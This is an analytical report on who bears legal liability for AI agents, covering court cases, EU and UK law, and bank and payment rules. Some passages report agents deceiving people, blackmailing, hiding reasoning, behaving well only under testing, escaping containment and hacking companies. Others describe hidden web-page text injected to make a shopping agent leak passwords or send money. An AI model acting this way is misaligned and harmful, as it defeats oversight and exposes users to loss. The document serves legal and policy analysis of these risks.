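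The table compares the parties who could be made responsible. A deployer is the business or public body that uses an AI system, and a developer is the company that builds the model or the agent.

| Candidate | What it controls | What it can see | Whether it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The task, and any step the agent asks permission for | The result, but often not how the agent reached it | Rarely, if the harm is serious |
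| Deployer | Where the agent works and what it has access to | Activity on its own systems | Usually, though a small firm may not |
| Developer | Training, built-in safeguards and updates | Whatever passes through its own servers | The largest can, but a start-up may not |
| Designated responsible entity | Whatever the law makes a condition of the role | Whatever records the law entitles it to | Yes, if the law requires assets or insurance |
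| The agent | Its own actions | Whatever its user and tools supply | No |

### The user

A user decides what to ask for but may have little control over how the agent does it. But the most important American ruling on agents so far treats the user as the one who acts. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against entering computers without authorisation, and in March 2026 a district court restricted the Assistant's use on Amazon's site.

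On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that restriction. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the statute applies to people and companies, and the judges considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person". They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an agent. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the Assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

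Perplexity did much of the work, though. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). But it was the user's computer that connected to Amazon. The court defined access as "entering a computer system itself", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), so a court might rule differently on an agent that browsed from its developer's own servers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users. A provider that does too much could become the responsible party, but nobody yet knows what the limit is.

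The judges ruled only on the computer-access laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. They also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, so it might have a claim against a shopper who broke those terms by using an agent. It is reasonable to expect a shopper to tell the agent the right shoe size, but much less reasonable to hold the shopper responsible for instructions that Perplexity's servers send to the browser.

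### The deployer

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flying to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy.

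British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, disagreed. It held Air Canada "responsible for all the information on its website", whether on an ordinary page or in a chatbot's answer, and ordered it to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts. The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, so it did not need to decide whether a chatbot can break the law.

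In June 2026, a German court also held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which had invented links between two Munich publishing companies and fraudulent schemes (Security Management, *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers*). Google argued that users could check the answers, but the court rejected this and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google both built and deployed the system, so the ruling does not show how a court would divide responsibility between two companies.

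DLA Piper (2026) thinks the two cases may be part of a trend towards holding companies strictly liable for what chatbots on their websites say, meaning that a company has to pay even if it took reasonable care. The evidence for such a trend is thin. *Moffatt* is a small claim in which the company was liable because it had been careless, and the German case is under appeal. Both concern chatbots that gave false information, which is a simpler situation than an agent spending money or deleting files.

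Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so that deployers answer for them as a company answers for a human who signs contracts in its name. The deployer chooses the job, decides which accounts and files the agent can use, and benefits when it works. Injured customers also usually know who the deployer is, even if they have never heard of the company that trained the model.

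Making the deployer responsible for everything would be unfair to some small businesses. They can't inspect a model's training or fix its faults, and their suppliers may have enough bargaining power to shift most of the legal risk onto them by contract. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, warns that this already happens with AI systems.

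### The developer

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant may still present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was at fault.

AB 316 probably changes little for now. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded using the argument the bill prohibits, and the claimant still has to prove every part of the case. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The exceptions largely answer that objection, but they also show how limited the law is. If a case like PocketOS's came before a California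 court, neither Cursor nor Anthropic could say that the agent alone was to blame, but each could still blame the other or PocketOS.

Federal officials seem to agree that people can't use an AI agent as an excuse. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. His position rules out holding the agent itself responsible but doesn't settle who should be.

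A developer may also become liable by taking over its customer's work. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged discrimination by Workday, which supplied employers' screening software. According to the website AI Standard of Care, he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software, and all had rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge let the claim proceed on the theory that the employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which made Workday their agent under anti-discrimination law. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. If the theory holds, a supplier can sometimes be liable for decisions its software makes for customers.

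The hardest question about a developer's liability is which harms the developer should have foreseen. Under negligence law, a claimant generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. An agent can choose a route to its goal that nobody programmed, and its developer may not be able to explain why. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if even reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care. That would give it a reason to deploy a risky agent less widely, as well as to build it more carefully.

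The European Union is moving in that direction for some harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless. But the directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury and damage to personal property. It does not cover the loss of a company's business data, so it would not have helped PocketOS.

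Sometimes the developer is the only party that could plausibly be held liable. Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke containment and hacked other companies, and that the law has no clear answer about liability. If a model escapes from its developer's own systems, no customer has chosen its task or given it access. The developer also controls the containment, so the case for making the developer pay is much stronger than if a customer had misused the agent.

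### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act gives developers and deployers different duties. It calls developers "providers" and defines a provider as a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to evaluate job or loan applicants. A provider must manage the system's risks, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. After the system goes on sale, the provider must monitor it and report serious incidents. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A deployer that thinks the system poses a serious risk must stop using it and tell the provider. Breaking these duties can bring either company a fine of up to €15 million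 or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small businesses.

This division mostly gives duties to the party able to carry them out. The provider can redesign the software, and the deployer can notice if it is rejecting every applicant over 50. Under the Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes on the provider's duties.

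The system has gaps in covering agents. This year's amendment postponed the high-risk duties, the first of which will not apply until December 2027. Many agents will not be high-risk anyway. An agent that shops for shoes is not, but it might become high-risk if its user asked it to sort job applications. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, already in force, but Interface says it is not yet clear how the Act will classify agents built on those models. The Act also largely exempts people who use AI for personal purposes, so the Amazon shopper would have no deployer's duties under it.

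### Shifting responsibility as autonomy rises

Britain names a company in advance to answer for each self-driving car. In their policy brief for Interface, Smakman, Soder and colleagues propose applying the principle behind this to AI agents, so that the less a user can control what an agent does, the more its developer would be liable for any harm.

The brief divides agents into five levels, based on how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and how freely they can use outside tools such as the web. At the first two levels, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains mostly liable. Responsibility starts to move towards developers at levels 3 and 4. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with very little human involvement, and the developer bears most of the liability. The brief is not entirely consistent about level 3, because in one place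 it leaves responsibility for those agents with the user.

"Developer" here includes the companies that supply the base model and those that build software around it. The brief suggests holding them jointly responsible, so a victim would not have to work out which company made the mistake. An insurer could pay the victim first and recover the money later, as Britain's motor insurers do.

The user would still have some responsibility at level 5. Otherwise people might use a highly autonomous agent for a task that didn't suit it, knowing that somebody else would pay. Interface therefore wants users to take reasonable care in choosing an agent and deciding to deploy it.

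Developers would have a reason to keep agents at lower levels of autonomy, for example by asking users to approve payments. This could make agents safer, but it could also lead developers to add approval requests mainly to protect themselves. Someone who has to approve 200 steps a day will soon stop reading them, and would then be in much the same position as the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash, formally in charge of a system designed by others. A court would need to ask whether the user could realistically have caught the mistake, not just whether they clicked "approve".

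The British law uses a pass-or-fail test for self-driving vehicles, which is easier to apply than a sliding scale with five levels. Interface acknowledges that researchers have not yet found a reliable way to measure an agent's autonomy, which depends on its tools and settings as well as its model. A user can change those settings during a task.

### How far is an agent like a car?

A British self-driving car will have one authorised driving system and one company that vouches for it. PocketOS's agent had neither. When several companies are behind an agent, joint responsibility would help a victim get compensation, but it does not settle who must fix the fault. If the law required all of them to fix it, each might wait for another to act. A regulator would do better to name one company and make sure its contracts let it demand changes from its suppliers.

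A car also has only one task, and everyone knows roughly what good driving is, so the British test can compare the car with a careful and competent driver. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online. The agent might have to deal with consumer law, tax, trademarks and customs in several countries, and no examiner could test it on all of them in advance. A company that vouched for the agent would be promising much more than a carmaker does.

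Cars have number plates, but people may not even know that they are dealing with an agent. Amazon alleged in its case against Perplexity that Perplexity had disguised its Assistant as an ordinary browser. Even when the victim knows that an agent was involved, the records may be hard to assemble because they can be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems, as HaystackID points out in its account of the case. An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent that has a different developer and user.

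Interface proposes labelling agents, logging their decisions and possibly giving each one an ID. The EU's AI Act already requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious, but this does not tell them whose system it is. A useful ID would have to lead to a company that can be sued or penalised, as a number plate leads to a registered keeper.

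The analogy with self-driving cars is weakest for models that anyone can download. Britain can withdraw a car's authorisation, and the car must then stop driving itself. A developer that has released its model freely can't recall the copies, see what they are doing or stop somebody removing the safeguards. The developer does decide what to release, so the law could require it to test the model first. But only the deployer can control what an agent built on that model does a year later, and a deployer who wants to commit fraud will not register voluntarily.

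The brief acknowledges that agents have no equivalent of Britain's authorisation scheme. It also says there was little evidence of how well the British law works, because no cars were yet using it.

Making a designated company answer for an agent is most realistic where someone can refuse the agent access, which is often not the case on the open web. A stock exchange can refuse orders that do not come through a broker, which is why American law can make the broker responsible for controlling them. Utah could similarly refuse to let software renew prescriptions unless a company agreed to answer for it.

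### Duties for the agent itself

Fining an agent would be pointless, but giving it legal duties could still affect how companies build it. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that the law should impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and should require developers to design agents that refuse to break the law even if their users tell them to.

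The proposal is aimed at future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, particularly when they work for governments. A human official may refuse an illegal order, but an agent designed only to be loyal would carry it out. Suing afterwards may not help, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state. O'Keefe and colleagues do not object to making users and companies liable as well. They see law-following design as a complement to liability, most useful where it is weak.

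Earlier writers usually imagined that programmers would have to translate each law into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can now read statutes and reason about them. An agent could look up the relevant law and, in a hard case, consult a lawyer.

An agent can't break a law that does not apply to it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares two solutions to this problem. Under what he calls the actual approach, the law imposes duties on the agent. If the agent fixed prices with a competitor, it would have violated competition law, just as a person would. Under the fictive approach, the agent would have no duties. Saying that it had broken the law would mean only that a human who did the same thing would have broken it.

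Britain already takes the fictive approach to traffic infractions by self-driving cars. This works well because humans and machines can commit the same infractions, such as running a red light. O'Keefe expects it to work less well for agents, which may copy themselves, talk to hundreds of people at once or erase their own memories. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each give a competitor one harmless fact, and together the facts reveal a company's pricing plans. It is hard to say what a human would have done wrong in the same position, because no human could be in it. The fictive approach also doesn't work for rules written only for AI, such as a ban on agents erasing their own records.

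The choice also affects compensation. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*, and some scholars want to apply it to the people and companies that use AI agents. But the rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort, which an AI agent with no legal duties can't do.

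Suppose a travel company takes every reasonable precaution, and its AI agent still sends a customer's passport details to a stranger. The customer could not win as Moffatt did, by showing that the company was careless. But if a human employee had carelessly sent the details, the company would be liable despite its precautions. Giving the agent actual legal duties would let a court treat its mistake the same way. A statute telling courts to judge the agent as if it were a human employee could also do this. O'Keefe accepts that, though he would rather not need the extra change. The statute seems simpler for a legislature that only wants to compensate victims.

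Giving AI agents legal duties without rights is a coherent idea, because the law already recognises some actors that lack the full rights of a person. The main criticism of law-following AI concerns engineering more than law, because developers may not be able to make agents keep obeying. In experiments, capable agents have deceived people and resorted to blackmail without anyone telling them to misbehave, sometimes ignoring explicit prohibitions and hiding parts of their reasoning. An agent might therefore obey the law during tests and break it once oversight weakened. A law that rewarded developers for passing those tests could reward them for agents that only appear to comply.

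This is a serious objection to relying on the agent's duties alone, but a weaker one to having those duties at all, since a company that also faced penalties would still have a reason to keep checking. Critics have suggested tests designed to catch agents that only pretend to comply, training that makes lawful conduct part of how a model represents itself, and monitoring after release. Monitoring matters most, because the worry is that an agent's behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

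### Can existing law cope?

Kolt and the newsletter Hyperdimensional both start from the law and economics of people who act for others, but reach different conclusions. An employer never knows everything an employee does, and the two may want different things. The usual remedies are to reward good work, monitor the employee and punish misconduct. Kolt argues that these may fail with AI agents, which make decisions nobody can interpret and work at unprecedented speed and scale. A bonus won't motivate software. A manager who reviews a clerk's work at the end of the day may be in time to correct a mistake, but an agent could have made thousands of transactions by then. Knight Capital's trading software, which was much less sophisticated, nearly ruined the firm in 45 minutes.

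Kolt concludes that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make their activities visible and assign liability for them. His argument is compatible with using incentives, since the companies behind an agent still respond to money and can slow it down, limit its spending or switch it off. But if they can't understand or predict the agent, a larger penalty may not help them work out what to change.

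Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* favors letting courts adapt agency law, the centuries-old rules about one person acting for another. It argues against trying to design a complete framework in advance, because nobody can foresee every problem that agents will cause. Courts have already dealt with trading bots and web-scraping bots by treating them as tools. A user would normally be responsible for everything an agent did on their behalf, including crimes, unless the agent went wildly beyond the scope of its job, as set by the user's prompts, the user agreement and the developer's instructions to the model.

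A user who asks for a flight and gets one on the wrong day might have to bear the cost, but a user whose agent kidnapped an airline executive's son to get the ticket presumably would not. For cases in between, the newsletter says "it depends" and would leave the decision to courts or a new kind of arbitration. Courts already decide similar questions, such as whether an employer must pay when a furniture mover hits a car on a detour to buy a lottery ticket.

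This is attractive for ordinary disputes about money, but the starting presumption is hard on users because it would make a shopper answer for a developer's bad design unless the agent's behaviour was extreme. The law does hold drivers responsible for misusing cruise control they don't understand, as the newsletter says, but drivers can see the road and press the brake.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also thinks that existing law can handle AI agents, but pays more attention to developers. He argues that agents resemble other products more than their critics admit. Proving that an agent caused a loss can be hard, but so can proving that a doctor's mistake made a patient worse, and courts have found ways to decide those cases. He proposes, among other refinements, treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, that would let a victim claim compensation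 without proving that the developer was careless.

The Perplexity case offers some support to both sides. The judges were able to apply a 1980s computer-crime law to an agent, but their ruling was provisional and covered only one statute and one product. Amazon could also afford to litigate. Someone who loses $40 to a stranger's agent probably won't sue, and may not be able to find out whose agent it was. Courts can develop the law case by case only if claimants can identify the defendant, so legislatures have a good reason to require the IDs and logs whichever theory of liability they prefer.

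## Which rules should be waived for an AI agent, and which reassigned?

An AI agent that shops and pays for an American consumer needs very few waivers. Most of the rules that apply either already allow automated transactions or bind a company that can comply. The law is much less settled on who bears the loss when the agent buys the wrong thing. In the autumn of 2026, several large banks changed their terms to make the customer bear that loss, and regulators started to examine whether this was fair.

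### Four questions

No statute sets out a test for choosing between exemption and reassignment. The experience with cars, drones, finance and prescriptions suggests asking four questions about each rule:

1. Does the rule demand a particular form, such as a human signature, or a result, such as an honest description?
2. Can the agent achieve the rule's purpose another way?
3. Does someone control the conduct and have the means to pay if it goes wrong?
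4. Is evidence missing that only a live trial can supply?

Waiving a rule that requires a particular form does little harm if the agent can serve the rule's purpose by other means, but otherwise it removes the protection. A rule that requires a result should stay in force, and the duty should go to whoever controls the conduct and can pay. If nobody meets both conditions, lawmakers can require insurance or bar the agent from the activity until somebody does.

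The question about evidence mostly affects timing. If officials already know what a general rule should contain, they should write it. If not, a temporary waiver can help them find out, provided they collect the data.

Some rules require both a formality and a result. Utah's waiver for prescription renewals, for example, set aside the formality of a prescriber's licence, but patients still need the competence that the licence is meant to guarantee.

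### Buying a washing machine

Suppose Dana, who lives in Minnesota, tells her agent to buy a washing machine for no more than $600 and gives it access to her bank account. The agent compares models, chooses one for $590 and accepts the shop's terms. It also accepts a $150 warranty, so $740 leaves her account. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, mention a real shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees.

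A human agent who overspent would owe Dana the extra $140. In Riedl and Desai's example, someone who may spend up to $100 on a delivery spends $150, and they must pay the $50 difference if that exceeds their authority. Dana's agent has no money, so she needs a rule that makes somebody else responsible. Five rules are relevant.

| Rule | Form or result? | Another way to serve its purpose? | Who has control and can pay? | Is a live trial needed? |
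|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts made by electronic agents | Neither, because it removes a form | Not needed | The developer has control, but the user pays | No |
| Unauthorised transfers | Result | Partly, through spending limits | The developer has control, and the bank can pay | Yes, to learn how often agents exceed limits |
| Money transmitter licensing | Both | Yes, if the money stays in the customer's bank | Whichever company holds the money | Rarely |
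| Identity checks | Mostly a result | Yes, with credentials the bank can verify | The bank | Yes, to test the credentials |
| Ban on deceptive practices | Result | No | The developer or the shop | No |

### Is Dana bound by the contract?

Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Section 14, which the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes publishes as *Automated Transactions*, lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The shop's checkout software and Dana's agent can therefore make a contract while she is asleep.

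A waiver would have nothing to remove here, because the states have already rewritten the rule for everyone.

Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, so it does not settle whether Dana must accept a warranty she never asked for. In their official comments, the drafters treat a program as the tool of whoever uses it, but they also foresaw software that could act autonomously and left courts room to adapt. Another section sometimes lets people undo their own mistakes when they deal with a machine that gives them no chance to correct the error, but this doesn't help Dana because her agent made the mistake.

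A legislature could reassign the loss by letting Dana cancel the warranty, but the shop would then bear the cost of a spending limit it couldn't see. It would be better to leave section 14 alone and deal with the $140 through the payment rules.

### Was the payment unauthorised?

Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts, limits what customers lose through unauthorised transfers. The limit is $50 if they report a lost card or stolen password within two business days. An unauthorised transfer is one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" that brings the consumer no benefit, according to the definition quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers*.

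The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer has given an "access device", until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The law firm DWT (2021) explains that the term covers a "card, code, or other means of access". Under the official commentary, the exclusion applies even if the person exceeds the authority the consumer gave them, for example if a relative borrows a card to buy milk but uses it to buy a television.

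Dana probably loses either way. If the agent is just her tool, as the appeals court thought Perplexity's shopping assistant was, she made the transfer herself. If the company running the agent made the transfer, she had given that company access.

Theft is less clear. Suppose hidden text on a fake shop's web page tricks the agent into revealing Dana's password, which a thief then uses to empty her account. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if a third party tricks the consumer into sharing her access details and then uses them to make it. A court might well treat tricking her software the same way. But if the hidden text makes the agent send the money itself, the bank can argue that the transfer came from an agent Dana had let into her account. It would be strange if her refund depended on this difference, since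 she loses the same money to the same thief either way.

Dana should not lose her refund for choosing a badly protected agent. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that banks cannot use a customer's negligence to decide how much of an unauthorised transfer she must bear.

Waiving Regulation E for agent payments would end the bank's duty to refund, leaving Dana to bear losses from theft as well as from mistakes. Reassignment fits better, but it would require Congress or the Bureau to decide who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions.

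### What the banks did in 2026

The largest American banks first tried to keep agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that in October Bank of America said it was limiting agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who was liable for payments they authorised. The bank also wanted a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready. Citi did not let agents log in or make transactions, though customers could still share read-only data through certain providers.

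Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks had detected agents breaking these policies by getting into accounts and even attempting transactions.

The banks also had a commercial reason to restrict agents, which could move customers' idle cash to accounts with better rates. Albu reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. The banks' worries about liability may still be sincere, and regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. But a customer whose savings earn nothing may need more protection from her bank's policy than from her agent.

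Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that, from 24 November, requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the full terms say that the bank does not review what agents do, even when someone has manipulated them with hidden instructions. Customers must revoke an agent's access themselves and keep proof that they did. Citi's new terms hold customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, and PNC and Citizens have made similar changes, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

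Wells Fargo already treated human helpers this way. Under its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force from May, a customer authorises everything her delegate does, including transactions she "did not want or intend". But she can ask a human delegate, such as her brother, to repay her, which she can't do with an AI agent.

The new terms probably change less than they appear to. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, forbids agreements that waive consumers' rights under it, and Faisal notes that Wells Fargo's clause is subject to applicable law. If a transfer is unauthorised under the federal definition, the bank still has to refund it. But a customer who reads that everything is her responsibility may never ask for a refund. Business customers have less protection, because Regulation E generally covers only personal accounts.

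In December 2026 California regulators were examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers, according to the trade publication PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

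### What the card networks are doing

The card networks have been more welcoming, unsurprisingly, since they earn money when people buy things. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) reports that Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, thinks consumers will gain confidence in agents by using them. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the networks are also shaping the rules for agents through payments between businesses.

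One technical problem is proving what the customer asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with partners including Mastercard and American Express, records the user's instructions in a digitally signed "mandate". Dana's bank could use this record to compare the $740 payment with her $600 limit, which it can't do if it sees only an ordinary payment to a shop.

Dana's rights also depend on how the agent pays. Federal credit card law lets a shopper dispute a charge for goods she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. Regulation E gives her no equivalent right for a payment from her bank account. If the agent paid from her bank account to avoid a small card fee, she could lose this protection, and she might not notice until something went wrong.

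### Who should bear a mistaken purchase?

A New York enforcement attorney disagreed with the banks' approach at an industry conference in November, saying that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026).

That seems right for Dana's purchase. She stated a clear limit, and she could not have done much more without doing the shopping herself. The agent's developer could have made the software check the total before paying. The bank could not have known about the limit. But if Dana had asked only for "a good washing machine" and later regretted the price, she should have to pay, because the agent did what she asked.

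The developer might be a start-up with no money. The bank could refund the customer first and then recover the money from the developer, as insurers of self-driving cars can in Britain. Banks would reasonably object to paying for the mistakes of a company they had not chosen. The law could let them refuse any agent whose developer had not agreed to repay them or could not show it was insured. The law would also have to stop banks from using that power to keep out agents that merely find better savings rates.

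Customers might falsely claim that an agent ignored their instructions, which is a good reason to require signed records. To set a price, an insurer would need to know how often agents exceed a stated limit, but nobody appears to have published that figure. A supervised trial with capped payments could measure it without waiving any of Dana's rights.

### Does the developer need a money transmitter licence?

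State licensing laws cover companies that move other people's money. Many states have adopted at least part of a model act that covers "receiving money for transmission". Licensees generally need a minimum net worth, a bond that can compensate customers, and safe assets worth at least as much as they owe.

If Dana's agent only tells her bank to pay the shop, its developer never receives her money and probably doesn't need a licence. If she first loads $600 into a wallet that the developer controls, the developer probably does need one. Waiving the licence would also remove the bond and reserves that protect Dana if the developer fails. When Synapse, a company that sat between customers and their banks, collapsed, much of the customers' money went missing.

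Reassigning the duty would achieve nothing because it already falls on the company, whether or not a human carries the money. The rule should stay as it is, and a developer that can't afford a licence can leave the money in the customer's bank.

An agent with its own digital wallet is a harder case, especially if no company controls the wallet. The agent can't be the licensee. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that American law cannot hold such a wallet responsible when problems arise. Regulators would have to decide whether the developer needs a licence for having set the wallet up, and should probably not allow the wallet to hold much money until they decide.

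### How does the bank know who is asking?

Federal rules require a bank to have procedures that let it "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The rules apply when someone opens an account, so they don't affect the washing machine. They would apply if Dana told her agent to open a savings account at another bank.

The bank must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify her identity. It doesn't have to see her in person, so her agent could supply the details, but so could a thief's agent. Many banks also use software from BioCatch that looks for signs such as how a customer types and the angle at which she holds her phone, but even an honest agent doesn't type or hold a phone. American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready* describes how hard it is to tell whether the other party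 is an agent and whether it is working for the real customer.

A full waiver would let the bank open accounts for people it couldn't identify, which would help money launderers. A narrower waiver could be useful. In June 2025 federal regulators let banks obtain a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of from the customer. The exemption changed how banks could get the number, but they still had to have it. Regulators could try something similar with a credential that proves Dana authorised a particular agent.

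The bank should keep the duty to know its customer, because it decides whether to open the account. The developer should have a new duty to make its agents identifiable. Riedl and Desai point out that the law of agency already encourages human agents to disclose whom they act for, so that the other party knows whom to hold responsible. Wells Fargo has reserved the right to make customers register their agents, according to Faisal, but a developer could register thousands of agents at once and keep the records up to date.

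### What if somebody deceives Dana, or her agent?

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and a company can break it without intending to deceive anyone. The ban already applies to the agent's developer and the shop. A waiver would free them from the duty not to mislead Dana, and it is hard to think of a useful product that would need such a waiver.

Most of the ban applies to agents without reassignment, but there are two gaps. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it from another seller for $450 because its developer has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did that would breach the duty of loyalty. The developer might be guilty of deception if it hid the deal, but a vague disclosure on page 30 of its terms could make that harder to prove. Riedl and Desai add that AI models are usually trained to be helpful, honest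 and harmless, but these aims do not fully cover loyalty. A law could require the developer to put the customer's interests ahead of its own when its agent shops for her.

The other gap concerns shops that deceive the software. A shop could use text hidden from Dana on its page to tell agents that the warranty is compulsory. The Commission normally asks whether a practice would mislead a reasonable consumer, but no consumer has seen this text. It might call the practice unfair instead. A short amendment would remove the doubt by treating misleading a consumer's agent as misleading the consumer.

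### Is sorting rule by rule too slow?

The strongest objection to going through the rules one at a time is that it takes too long and can still easily miss a loss that no single rule covers. Dana's one purchase involves state contract law, a federal payments regulation, state licensing, bank rules and the Federal Trade Commission. Each authority could apply its own rule correctly and Dana would still be $140 short. The contract may be valid, the transfer counts as authorised, the developer never held her money, the bank knows who she is, and the shop described its warranty honestly.

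A blanket waiver would be quicker, but Dana would still not get her $140. She would also lose her refund for stolen money and her protection against misleading sellers, and the waiver could be granted without anyone noticing this gap. Texas's blanket exemption for automated lorries left a similar question open about warning triangles.

This answers the complaint about gaps better than the complaint about speed. But a reassignment can also be broad, as Britain's is for traffic offences. A legislature could make the developer pay for any purchase that breaks a limit the customer has recorded, and sort out the individual rules later. This would work less well than it does for cars because people can disagree about what counts as "a good washing machine", although a spending limit of $600 is clear enough.
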